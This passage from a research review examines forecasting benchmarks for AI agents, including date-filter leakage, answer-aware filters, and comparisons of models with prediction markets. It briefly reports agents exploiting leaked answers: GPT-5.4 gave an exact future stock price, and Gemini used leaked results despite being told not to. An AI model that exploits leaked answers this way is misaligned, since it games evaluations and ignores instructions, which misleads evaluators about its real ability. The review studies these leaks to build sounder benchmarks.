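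The same stage checks whether the price moved toward the truth. An event stays if the daily rises and falls in the winning option's price add up to at least 50 percentage points, or if at least a fifth of that movement was a net move toward the truth. An event in which the winner's price rose steadily from 20 to 30 percent therefore stays, while the reverse movement would remove it. As a result, the remaining events with little price movement are ones in which the market became more accurate. This exaggerates how much the market improves over an event's life, and probably how much agents gain from following the same news. The two price rules together removed 45 of 423 events, so they can't matter as much as the trading rule unless those events were extreme.

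Forecast-Dojo's evidence check is much safer than Hindcast's because the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was not told who had won. It read 15 articles from before the market closed and judged whether a competent forecaster could reach a well-founded view. The check should narrow the market's lead because it removes events that traders understood through sources outside the archive. This limits the test to events that the news covered well, but does not select them by outcome.

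### How the dates bend it

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) shows that whether a model beats the market can depend on when the two are compared. Ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17 percent better than the market's just after opening but 83 percent worse just before closing, when the market's score is so low that a small absolute gap makes a large percentage. Only four of the ten models beat the market at the first point, and none did at the last. Averaged over all five points, Claude's score was 7 percent worse than the market's, though it would have come out ahead in a benchmark that used only one early date per market.

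How close the market price was to 0 or 100 percent mattered just as much. Seven of the ten models beat the market when the price was between 40 and 60 percent, but all ten were far behind when it was below 10 or above 90 percent. Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and their agents searched the live web with a date filter that may have let later information through. Still, the pattern implies that leaving out near-certain markets makes agents look better against the market, even when the rule for excluding them doesn't depend on the outcome. Forecast-Dojo's two-day gap before the close has a similar effect, because it omits the days when prices are most accurate.

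Forecast-Dojo's preference for days with large price moves could help either the agent or the market. The agent can read the report traders are reacting to if it is in the archive, but if they are reacting to a rumor or a post on social media, the price reflects information the agent can't find.

Forecast-Dojo gives the agent a small advantage on these days because it averages the price over the whole day, while the agent can read every article from that day. If news at noon moves an option from 30 to 70 percent, the recorded price is about 50 percent. An agent that reads the noon report and forecasts 70 percent then appears to beat the traders, even though they had also reached 70 percent by the evening. The date rule is adjustable, so anyone could test how much of the gap depends on these choices by running the same agents on randomly chosen days, with the day's last price as the baseline.

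### Training on replayed events

A replay can also be used to train models. In a first trial, Ye, Wang and colleagues recorded a large Qwen3 model as it researched and forecast 1,028 of the training events, then trained a smaller Qwen3 model to imitate the transcripts. On the 230 test events, the smaller model's score improved from 0.924, which is worse than spreading probability evenly across the outcomes, to 0.749, which is slightly better. Its accuracy rose from 34.8 to 42.8 percent.

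The small model learned from a stronger model's behavior, so this trial is only indirect evidence about learning from outcomes. The small model also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast after training, up from 1.4, and some of the gain may come from doing more research. An easy way to test this would be to prompt the untrained model to search more often.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) did train on outcomes. Their agent researched 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, and its reward was one minus its Brier score. They kept questions priced between 10 and 90 percent at the simulated date, whatever happened later, which avoided the problem with Forecast-Dojo's certainty filter. If prices are calibrated before such a selection, they remain calibrated after it.

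Training lowered the agent's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and reduced the number of searches it made. On 265 later questions, the trained agent scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Both did slightly worse than a constant guess, which scores 0.25, while the market scored 0.189. Letting the agents see the market price improved their scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times as much as training did, so one visible price could reverse a ranking.

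*Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe published by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses the same reward but no searching. The model reads summaries attached to old markets from Prophet Arena and gives a probability. Training events closed before October 20, 2025, and validation events first appeared on or after that date. The recipe excludes the 49 events that were open across the cutoff. Training improved GLM-5.3's Brier score on the validation questions from 0.205 to 0.153, and Qwen3.8-27B's from 0.200 to 0.171. Always predicting the share of Yes outcomes in the training set would score 0.229.

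Splitting events by time keeps a model from training on the test answers, but it does not prevent bias from filters applied to both halves. Forecast-Dojo applied the same outcome-dependent filters to its training and test events. A model trained on the outcomes could learn, for instance, that near-certain favorites lose unusually often, because the certainty filter removed many that won. This would raise its test score while making its forecasts on real markets worse. Scoring a trained model on unfiltered events or open questions would reveal the problem.

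Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70 percent chance gets a poor score three times in ten. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from rewarding a model for matching prices in heavily traded markets, which are much less random than single outcomes. However, a model trained to copy prices will also copy the traders' mistakes.

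In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) train a forecasting agent without using question outcomes. Another language model grades how well the agent searched, weighed its evidence and justified each change of probability, so training can include questions that are still open. On 126 Polymarket questions, their 35-billion-parameter model scored 0.147, compared with 0.205 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the human baseline.

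Chai and colleagues support the approach with 150 transcripts on 30 questions, in which forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as forecasts without them. They take this as proof that checking outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning. It could also mean that the errors they counted do little harm to accuracy, and 30 questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

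## Searching the web as of a past date: Agentic Time Machine and FABench

The closed archives in FutureSim and Forecast-Dojo cannot return today's pages, but they also lack whatever their news crawler missed, such as many company announcements and regulators' notices. Agentic Time Machine and FABench let agents search the present-day web, and both try to remove anything that appeared after the simulated date. Many earlier replays relied on a search engine's date filter for this, which works badly.

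### What a date filter lets through

A search engine gives each page one date, but the page's text can change after that date. El Lahib and colleagues found examples when they audited the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. One of their questions, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. A missile database first published in 2017 passed the filter, although its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. So did a 2016 article whose text did not reveal the answer but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

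The date on a page can also be wrong. For a question on whether another country would join NATO, the filter let through a page supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining in 2023. A page can also reveal the answer by leaving something out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and includes no war, so a reader can infer that none began before 2024.

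To find out how common such pages are, the researchers took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each. They limited the results to pages dated before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from each search engine. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each page alongside the question and its answer, and rated how much the later information revealed about the answer.

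| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages checked | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

The last two rows matter most, because much of the later information had no bearing on the question. The model's ratings are imperfect but usable. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same rating 76 percent of the time, and most of the other ratings differed by one step.

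About 46 percent of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27 percent for 2025, presumably because publishers had had less time to change the newer pages. A replay set a few months in the past will still leak some later information, but it should leak less than one set several years back.

El Lahib and colleagues also measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025. With no pages, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244. With only clean pages, about 74 per question, it scored 0.242. With only the pages that strongly hinted at the answer or revealed it, about five per question, its score improved to 0.108.

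An ordinary replay would probably show a smaller effect, because the researchers chose questions that each had at least one page revealing the answer, and the model read the leaky pages without dozens of clean ones around them. But the clean pages barely helped this model, so if it had searched with only a date filter, nearly all of its apparent benefit from research would have come from leakage.

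### A filter that knows the answer

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, put a language model between the agent and the web. The agent searches Google and opens pages as usual, but the filter checks everything before the agent sees it. The filter knows the question, the simulated date and the correct answer. It removes a search result or page in either of two cases:

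- the text states or strongly implies the answer, whatever its date;
- the text carries a date later than the simulated date, whether of publication, of an update or of an event it describes.

Pages with no clear date get through unless they give away the answer.

The researchers tested five models on 61 past questions from FutureX, both on the open web and with the filter. Scores run from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and harder questions count for more. The models scored between 48 and 69 on the open web, and the filter lowered their scores by 25 to 37 points. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 64.4 on the open web, 33.1 with the filter and 15.1 with no tools.

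One question was about Apple's highest share price on January 23, 2026. Without the filter, GPT-5.4 gave the exact figure, $249.41, in all three runs. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. These are sensible forecasts, since the price had reached $251 the day before.

The large drop shows that agents look up answers when they can. The comparison was with unrestricted search, so it doesn't show how much the filter adds to an ordinary date filter. It also doesn't show that the filter caught everything, and some of the drop may come from removing legitimate evidence.

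To estimate how often the filter missed leaks or blocked safe content, the researchers labeled 150 outputs from each tool without looking at the filter's decisions. In the search results, the filter missed 2 of 26 leaks. One missed snippet, from a page dated April 2019, named *Hoppers* as the top film at the box office in March 2026. The filter caught all 41 leaks in the opened pages, but 14 of the 55 pages it blocked were safe.

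One of those safe pages was *Variety*'s final list of predictions for the 2026 Oscar nominations, published two days before the announcement. The question was whether *Bugonia* would be nominated for Best Picture. *Variety* predicted that it would, and the filter blocked the page because it implied the correct answer. A forecaster in January could have read that page and should have taken it into account.

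Wang and colleagues object to answer-aware filters for this reason, and the objection is strong because these filters consistently shift the evidence away from the correct answer. Suppose ten critics predict whether a film will get a nomination, and eight say yes. If the film is nominated and the filter removes half of the correct predictions, the agent sees four for and two against, so the majority for the right answer shrinks from 80 percent to 67 percent. If the film is not nominated, the filter removes one of the two correct predictions, and the majority for the wrong answer grows from 80 percent to 89 percent.

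Chai and colleagues would rather lose a good page than let a leaked answer through. They argue that an agent that sees the answer can stop thinking, while one that loses a good page can search for another. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found similar predictions in *The Hollywood Reporter* and elsewhere. But replacement pages have to pass the same filter, so an agent cannot count on finding them.

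The blocking itself could also leak information, because the agent gets a message that access is restricted when the filter blocks a page. An agent that got this message mostly for pages predicting a nomination might conclude that the nomination happened. Nobody has shown that agents do this, but the tester could rule it out by returning the same error for blocked pages and broken links, as FABench does.

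### What a blind filter removes

A filter can also work without access to the question or the answer, so that it cannot favor one answer over another. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) starts with date-limited search, then uses a small language model to check each result against the cutoff. The model drops any result that mentions something tied to a later date, as well as any unclear case.

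The researchers also had four models answer 300 questions from FutureX's archive with no search, with search under the date limit alone, and with search under both the date limit and the filter. They used saved search results to keep the available evidence fixed. The Time Machine tests did not include this comparison.

| Model (score out of 100) | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
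|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points. In a separate test of 27 model configurations, all with the filter, the best scored 11 points higher than the worst. A weak model tested with a date limit alone could therefore outscore a strong one tested with the filter.

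Leakage does not account for all of the 13 to 16 points. The filter kept only 40 to 43 percent of the results, and its rule also excludes legitimate material such as published schedules and predictions about later events. It also made mistakes, such as removing a page from September 2025 as later than an April 2026 cutoff. A blind filter avoids tilting the evidence toward one answer, but it can still remove much that forecasters would have wanted to read.

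### FABench: questions about events still to come

FABench combines a blind filter with questions written mostly from sources dated before the simulated date of July 1, 2026. Language-model agents wrote 254 of the 287 questions, and the other 33 come from Polymarket.

Many of the agents' questions concern scheduled releases, such as company earnings, central-bank decisions and official statistics. An agent picks releases from calendars published before July 1, and a template turns each into a question. A fixed rule sets the threshold:

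- for a statistic, the latest value first published before July 1;
- for a central bank, the interest rate in force;
- for a market price, the close on June 30;
- for earnings, the midpoint of the company's own guidance, or the previous year's figure if there is none;
- for a film's opening weekend, the opening of its predecessor.

Without a fixed rule for setting the threshold, someone who knows that a film earned $43 million could choose a threshold that makes the answer Yes or one that makes it No.

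Questions about one-off events such as elections and drug approvals need a different source. The agents search news and event calendars from before July 1 for events that were still undecided, and the developers search Polymarket for markets that were open on that date. A second agent checks that each agent-written question has a clear resolution and was still open. The rules also allow only one main question per family of events, which should prevent clusters like BTF-2's questions about Gaza.

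Wang and colleagues can build a FABench question set for any past date that their news archive covers, without saving web pages for each question in advance, as FutureSearch's question sets require. They had already built two sets for March 1, 2026.

The developers acknowledge that the first release does not fully follow this design. The agents that wrote the first round of questions could search the open web, where outcomes were already visible. That round produced the 56 agent-written questions on geopolitics, sports, culture and weather, and some of the 21 on health, which together make up at least a fifth of the benchmark. Fixed thresholds reduce the effect of hindsight on some of these questions, but it could still have influenced which events the agents asked about. Experts also chose the final Polymarket questions from a ranked list of markets that had already resolved.

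FABench's deadlines also allow the logical leakage that Paleka and colleagues described. The benchmark includes only questions settled by September 17, but some have deadlines as late as the end of December. Such questions rarely resolve early as No, so a deadline after September 17 suggests that the answer is Yes. The GPT models could in principle have detected this, because the software they ran in gave them the actual date of the test. The median deadline is 62 days after July 1, so more than half of the questions do not have this problem.

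### Half archive, half screened web

When an agent searches, half of the result slots go to an offline archive and half to the live web. The archive holds 20.1 million English news pages that Common Crawl captured between September 2025 and July 1, 2026, and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before July 1. The ranking uses only statistics from these documents, so later events cannot affect it.

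The web half goes through several steps.

1. The tool runs the query on Google with a date limit and fetches each page as it reads today.
2. It rejects prediction-market sites and replaces Wikipedia pages with old versions.
3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviews every other page, knowing the simulated date but not the question or the answer. It first cuts out menus, advertisements and lists of related stories.
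4. It then judges whether the remaining text was public before July 1. If the text contains later information or its timing stays unclear, the agent gets nothing from that page.

These steps address the main failures of date filters. Cutting the list of related stories from the 2016 missile article would have made it safe, and the reviewer would have withheld the entire updated missile database. The reviewer allows a prediction published before July 1, even if it came true. It also withholds undated pages, which Agentic Time Machine lets through. In one of Chai and colleagues' tests, an undated LinkedIn post gave the Nikkei share index's value from another day, and GPT-5.4 used that number as its forecast.

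Google's present-day ranking still determines which web pages reach the reviewer. Wang and colleagues criticize FutureSearch's RetroSearch for relying on this ranking, but half of their own search results have the same weakness. Those results may also change if someone repeats the search later.

In the runs that used only the web half, the reviewer withheld 16.0 percent of 302,561 pages, counting a page each time a search returned it. That is well below the 27 percent of pages in which El Lahib and colleagues found later information for 2025. FABench's pages had only a few months to change, and the reviewer can keep a page by removing its sidebar.

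To test the reviewer's consistency, the researchers had the same model judge 3,087 pages twice, at low and at high reasoning effort. The two judgments agreed on 95.7 percent of pages. The high-effort review flagged only 14 pages, or 0.5 percent, as containing later information after they passed at low effort. This suggests that more careful reading would change little. The test doesn't reveal leaks that the model misses at both settings. A different model or human reviewers would be a better check for those.

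### What search added for eight models

Wang and colleagues ran eight models on the same questions under four conditions. They scored the forecasts on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Because 62 percent of the questions resolved Yes, always answering 62 percent would score 51.5.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
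| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

(The GPT models declined some questions, mostly political ones, in the two middle conditions, so those scores rest on slightly fewer questions.)

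Search helped all eight models, and those that read more pages generally gained more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best without search. When it could search, it read less than one page per question, and three other models overtook it.

The archive alone produced about four fifths of the total gain. Common Crawl had saved the archive's news pages before July 1, so this is the study's best evidence that the gains come from real research. Leaks through the web can hardly explain more than the remaining fifth of the average gain, if they explain any of it.

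All eight models did slightly better with the screened web alone than with the archive alone, by 0.9 points on average on the questions they all answered. Some of that could be leakage, but the web also has company and regulatory pages that the archive lacks. The advantage was clearest in health, where many questions depend on such pages. An agent could reasonably look for a drug's planned decision date on a regulator's page, but staff would update that page after the decision, so it could also reveal the outcome. Reading the pages agents used on these questions would show which explanation is right.

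The agent did no better with both sources than with one, within the margin of error. When the three search conditions gave different scores for a question, the run with both sources was the best about a third of the time and the worst about a third of the time, as one would expect from rerunning the same agent.

The benefit of search may also depend on the questions. On the 232 agent-written questions set on March 1, 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 54.1 without search, 52.6 with the archive and 53.6 with the screened web. Two smaller Qwen models gained little or nothing from search. These runs used an earlier version of the software with a limit of 20 tool calls instead of 100, and the questions concerned events further in the future. Either difference could explain the result, and rerunning the March questions with the current software would help separate them.

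### Where search did not help

To find out where agents go wrong, Wang and colleagues counted the questions on which the models' average Brier score was above 0.25, which is worse than the score of a constant 50 percent forecast. Search lowered the average to 0.25 or below on 41 of these questions but raised it above 0.25 on 11 others. On another 76, the average was above 0.25 with or without search.

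Those 76 are not necessarily mistakes. A forecast scores worse than 0.25 whenever it gives the actual outcome less than a 50 percent chance, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 70 percent sure every time will do that on 30 percent of questions. With search, the models averaged worse than 0.25 on 87 of 287 questions, which is also 30 percent. The count alone is therefore weak evidence about the quality of their reasoning, and the individual cases are more useful.

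Search helped, for example, on a question about whether South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate at 2.50 percent in July. The bank raised the rate. Without search, models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and put the chance of a hold at 60 to 83 percent. With search, they found a split vote and hints from the governor, and none put the chance above 30 percent.

Web search made forecasts worse on a question about whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by September 15. With only the archive, no model put the probability above 40 percent. On the web, some models found a launch window circulating on social media and gave it more weight than a more recent statement from the program's head, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. Four models raised their forecasts to between 50 and 75 percent, and no launch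 took place. This looks like an error of judgment, since the official statement was available at the time.

Disney's live-action *Moana* is a less convincing case. Models put the chance that it would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend at 72 to 99 percent, and industry forecasts were well above that amount. The film earned $43.1 million, less than anyone had publicly predicted. A forecast of 99 percent was too confident, but 75 or 80 percent would have been reasonable, and a good human forecaster would probably have been wrong too.

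The clearest mistake involved a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness, which the U.S. Mint released before the question's deadline. Models had read, correctly, that a gold coin takes months to produce, but they applied that schedule to every Trump coin and overlooked a one-dollar coin on a faster schedule.

### When one result in a hundred matters

No filter for the live web is perfect, so Ma and colleagues measured how many leaks got past OracleProto's. They had GPT 6.1 Sol check 10,000 search results that had passed the filter, and it flagged 137 (1.37 percent) for reporting facts from after the cutoff. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results the model had cleared. With a sample of that size, the model could still have missed a few dozen leaks, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.7 percent.

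*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a similar rate for a forecasting agent tested on past ForecastBench questions. The agent's search tool combines a date limit with a language-model filter and blocks any web address named in the question. Its data tools stop at the simulated date. A second model rechecked 2,272 search results. By its labels, the filter had removed 320 of 341 leaks, along with 577 harmless results. The 21 missed leaks made up 1.5 percent of the results that reached the agent. No person verified the labels, and the second model sometimes mislabeled harmless text as a leak.

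A leak rate of 1.5 percent per result leads to a much higher rate per question, because an agent reads many results for each question. Murphy's agent saw about 18 for each question on which it searched the web. If each result had a 1.5 percent chance of being a leak, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.985^18, or about 24 percent. The actual share of questions with at least one leak was lower, at 18 percent (14 of 76), because some questions had several.

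The content of the leaked results matters even more. El Lahib and colleagues' figures imply that only about one in a hundred pages found through Google revealed an answer, yet 41 percent of the questions had at least one such page. If an agent would score 0.20 without leaks, but finds the outcome stated for a tenth of the questions and scores 0 on those, its average improves to 0.18. On FABench, the first- and fourth-ranked models are only 0.008 apart on the same scale. Agents that read more pages would also benefit more from leaks, so even a low leak rate could change a ranking.

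One OracleProto question shows how much a single search result can affect a model's answer. It asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix and allowed evidence dated up to June 7, by which time a news report had named them. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and answered correctly in all three runs. At its default setting, the same model did not search and got all three drivers wrong every time. The audit doesn't count the report as a leak because its date was within the limit.

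Most later facts are much less revealing than that. Murphy acknowledges that the share of questions with a leak does not measure how much the forecasts changed. Rerunning the agent on those 14 questions without the flagged results would measure that change directly.

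## ForecastGym: recording searches while questions are open

Agentic Time Machine and FABench search the web after the events and then try to remove everything that appeared too late. Tao and colleagues run their searches while the questions are still open and save the results. A page that a search service returned on September 20 must have been on the web by then, even if it has no date or a wrong one. Once the outcomes are known, any model can forecast from the saved results.

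ForecastGym is still a replay, because the models make their forecasts after the events, but its searches were recorded while the questions were open, so the evidence does not have to be reconstructed. FutureSearch also saves pages in advance, but uses Google's present-day ranking to choose among them. ForecastGym saves the results each search service returned at the time, so later events cannot affect which pages are selected either.

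### Collecting the record

The questions come from Polymarket and Kalshi and close within two weeks. Tao and colleagues drop markets priced below 10 or above 90 percent and those closing within 48 hours. A language model removes questions with vague rules, and the final selection includes at most one question per real-world event. This filtering happens before the outcomes are known, so it cannot favor one outcome, unlike the filters in Hindcast and Forecast-Dojo.

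Every two days, the software collects evidence on each open question.

1. A language model plans up to four searches. They cover the source that will settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome may fail.
2. The software sends these searches to four commercial services. Serper returns Google's results. Tavily and Parallel, built for language-model agents, return page content or excerpts chosen for the query. Exa searches its own index by meaning.
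3. If a service's results leave a gap, the language model sends that service up to two more searches.
4. The software stores every result with its source, query and time of retrieval.

Collection stops at the question's deadline, the start of the event or the settlement, whichever comes first. If a collection runs late, the software marks it as missed, since nobody can go back and repeat it. This is the method's main drawback. ForecastGym's developers have to wait for new events, while FABench's can build a question set for a past date.

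The first batch opened on September 14, 2026, and ran for 14 days. It has 150 questions and about 131,000 search results, and the searches cost around $130. The results form 614 evidence states, each containing what the search services returned for one question on one date. By the time of the paper, 144 questions had settled and could be scored.

The evidence changed quickly. At a question's second collection, 71 percent of the web addresses were new, and more than 40 percent were new at each later collection. Across all its collections, a question accumulated 374 addresses, about three times as many as the services returned on a single date.

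### Searching then and searching later

Let *W*_t be everything on the web up to the simulated date *t*, and let *S*(*Q*, *W*) be the results of running the searches *Q* on the web *W*. A replay that searches at a later date *T* and filters by date gives the agent

{*d* in *S*(*Q*, *W*_T) : date(*d*) ≤ *t*},

which means the documents *d* found on the later web whose stated date is no later than *t*. ForecastGym gives the agent *S*(*Q*, *W*_t), the results of a search on the web as it was.

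The date filter drops pages that have no date, even if they were available at the time, and only 36.8 percent of the documents in ForecastGym's record have a date. It also lets through old pages with newer text, a problem El Lahib and colleagues had found. For example, a sports site may later replace a game preview with the final score.

Tao and colleagues had saved the original results, so they could compare them with a later search. For each of 60 settled questions, they reran two of the original searches with the search services' date filters set to the last date in the record. A language model that knew the outcomes checked the results for information from after that date. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, then forecast from each set of results.

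| Search results | Questions where the results all but stated the outcome | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, searched later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, searched later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, searched later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

(Parallel's filter can only exclude older pages, so it has no row.)

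A model that trails the market with the saved results appears to be far ahead of the market with Exa's filtered results. The market price scored 0.176 on the full batch. A difference between the services cannot explain this, because Gemini scored almost the same with Exa's saved results as with Tavily's. The improvement was statistically significant with every service except Serper.

Some of the 10 percent of cases in the first row are false alarms, such as an article about an earlier game. Others involve facts that were already public, such as a film whose review score had passed the threshold in the question. Saving search results in advance keeps out later information, but it doesn't exclude questions whose answers are already on the web.

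Gemini did not make full use of the leaks. If it had scored 0 on the 92 percent of questions whose answers Exa's results revealed and 0.25 on the rest, its average would have been 0.02. ForecastGym's standard prompt includes an instruction not to use knowledge of later events, which may have slightly reduced Gemini's use of the leaks but clearly did not prevent it.

These rates are higher than in the earlier audit of Google's date filter, where researchers checked about 100 pages per question and found a revealing page for 41 percent of questions, even though the filtered searches here returned only 12 to 16 results per question. The type of question probably matters. Of the 60 questions, 44 were about sports and culture, and most leaks were final scores, earnings releases and lists of product changes. The result of a football match appears on almost every later page about it, while the outcome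 of a diplomatic dispute may be harder to find. The 92 percent rate therefore shows how badly a filter can fail on questions like these, but other topics may leak less.

### Changing one part at a time

Tao and colleagues describe a forecast with the formula

*p*_t = *f*(*q*, *E*_t, *M*_{t−1}).

Here *p*_t is the probability the agent gives on date *t*, *f* is the model, *q* is the question and *E*_t is the evidence from that date. *M*_{t−1} is the memory the agent carries over from the previous date. In the standard setup, this memory consists of the last forecast, the reasons for it, and a short set of notes that the agent rewrites each time.

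The agent goes through a question's dates in order and makes one forecast on each. Before the agent sees the evidence, the software merges near-duplicates and hides results dated after the simulated date. It also hides the 6.5 percent of results that show the question's own market price.

To measure the effect of one part, the researchers replace it and keep the others the same. If *L* is the average Brier score and *k* is the search service, the effect of replacing model *f* with model *f*′ is

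*L*(*f*′, *k*, *M*) − *L*(*f*, *k*, *M*).

The effects of the search service and the memory follow in the same way. The standard comparison is Gemini 3.8 Flash with notes and Tavily's results, which scored 0.218 on the last date of each question. Replacing one part at a time gives these scores:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 |
| Search service | Serper | 0.255 |
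| Memory | None | 0.230 |

Only changing the search service made a statistically significant difference to this score. In an ordinary live test, each agent does its own searches, so a gap of 0.037 between two agents could look like a difference in reasoning even if it came entirely from the search results.

### The models and the market

Four of the models came out before the batch opened, so they cannot have learned the outcomes in training. GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the collection period, and the researchers leave it out of the ranking. These are the scores on each question's last date:

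| Forecaster | From memory | With Tavily's results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (unranked) | 0.266 | 0.208 |
| Market price | | 0.176 |

When answering from memory, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. The saved evidence improved all of them, though the improvement was statistically significant only for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini. The top three models are too close to rank. Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly behind them because it was too confident that some events would not happen. When it gave a probability near 5 percent, the event happened 38 percent of the time. In one case, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 football game for reports on the coming match.

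All the models trail the market, and combining them doesn't help. The average of the four ranked models scored 0.219. Even a blend that gave the market 80 percent of the weight scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone.

The market was much better than the models at telling likely events from unlikely ones, although their Brier scores were close. About 46.5 percent of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who always predicts that rate scores about 0.249. Across all dates, the models' average forecast scored 0.224, an improvement of 0.025 over that baseline, while the market scored 0.199, an improvement of 0.050. The two were about equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the difference comes from what Tao and colleagues call resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to questions that turn out differently. By their calculation, the models' average forecast had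 about half the market's resolution.

The market became more accurate as events approached. Its score improved from 0.215 at the opening to 0.176 on the last date, while the models' scores stayed roughly flat. *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, the earlier paper on Prophet Arena, similarly reports that models combine new information more slowly than markets do when a question is close to resolving. In the earlier *TimeSeek* tests, the best models beat the market just after it opened, which no model did in ForecastGym. ForecastGym starts following a market at most two weeks before it closes, when that early advantage may already be gone.

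A forecaster that is less accurate than the market could still make money if it knew when the market was wrong. ForecastGym tests this by simulating a trader that bets a dollar on a model's side whenever the model's forecast differs from the price by more than 5 percentage points. When the trader sold at the next date, it lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar, a significant loss for three of the four models. ForecastGym attributes the loss to prices moving away from the models' forecasts, but trading costs explain a good part of it. Kalshi's fee on a contract with price *c* is 0.07*c*(1 − *c*). A dollar buys two contracts at 50 cents, and the fees are 3.5 cents to buy them and another 3.5 to sell them at the same price, so a trader with no skill would lose at least 7 cents.

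Holding the contracts until they settled reduced the losses to between 4 and 6 cents. The intervals run from losses of more than 20 cents to gains of about 20, so a batch of this size can't rule out a useful trading strategy. In another test, Gemini saw the market price and chose its own trades. Its forecasts moved about halfway to the market price and improved by 0.018, but it still made no significant profit.

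### Missed information or misread information

More than half of the evidence states are about the winner, margin or total score of a sports match, and the models came within 0.004 of the market on these. Almost all of the gap comes from other subjects, such as album sales, awards, politics and economics, where the models must have trailed by roughly 0.05. A benchmark with less sport would probably show a larger lead for the market.

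The models may also have seen human odds on the matches, because the software hides the question's own price but may let through match previews that quote a bookmaker. If many got through, the small gap on sports partly reflects copying those odds. Removing all betting odds from the record and rerunning the models would test this.

To explain the rest of the gap, Tao and colleagues examined the 111 evidence states where the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. They gave Gemini the outcome and asked it to identify a fact, available beforehand, that would have improved the forecast. Gemini then looked for that fact in the evidence the models had seen, in results hidden by the price filter, in the other services' results, and finally in Tavily's later results with an early enough date. The first place that contained the fact determined the state's label.

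By this count, missed public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misread information. The most common cause was a fact that another service had returned or that the planned searches had never looked for. Sometimes the information was in a sales tracker or a data dashboard, which search engines do not index well. One album sold 61,000 units in its first week, but every service had returned forecasts of at most 46,000, while traders had put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99 percent.

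Misreading also produced some large errors. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week when the canal's limits allowed at most 226. All the models had read about the limits, yet three put the chance at 43 to 60 percent, compared with the market's 6 percent.

The three-to-one ratio is weaker evidence than these cases, because the judge was given the outcome. With hundreds of pages on each question, such a judge can often find one that pointed the right way, even if a sensible forecaster would have ignored it at the time. Choosing the states where the models did much worse than the market adds to the problem, since the market was lucky in some of them. One could estimate the bias by giving the judge the wrong outcome for some questions and counting how often it still finds a decisive missing fact.

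The researchers also sorted the evidence by whether it pointed toward the outcome. When it did, the models did about as well as the market or slightly better. The whole gap came from states where the evidence was mixed or misleading. Any forecaster who relies on the evidence more heavily than the market does would show this pattern, as Hindcast's coverage test illustrated, so the pattern explains little about why the models fell behind.

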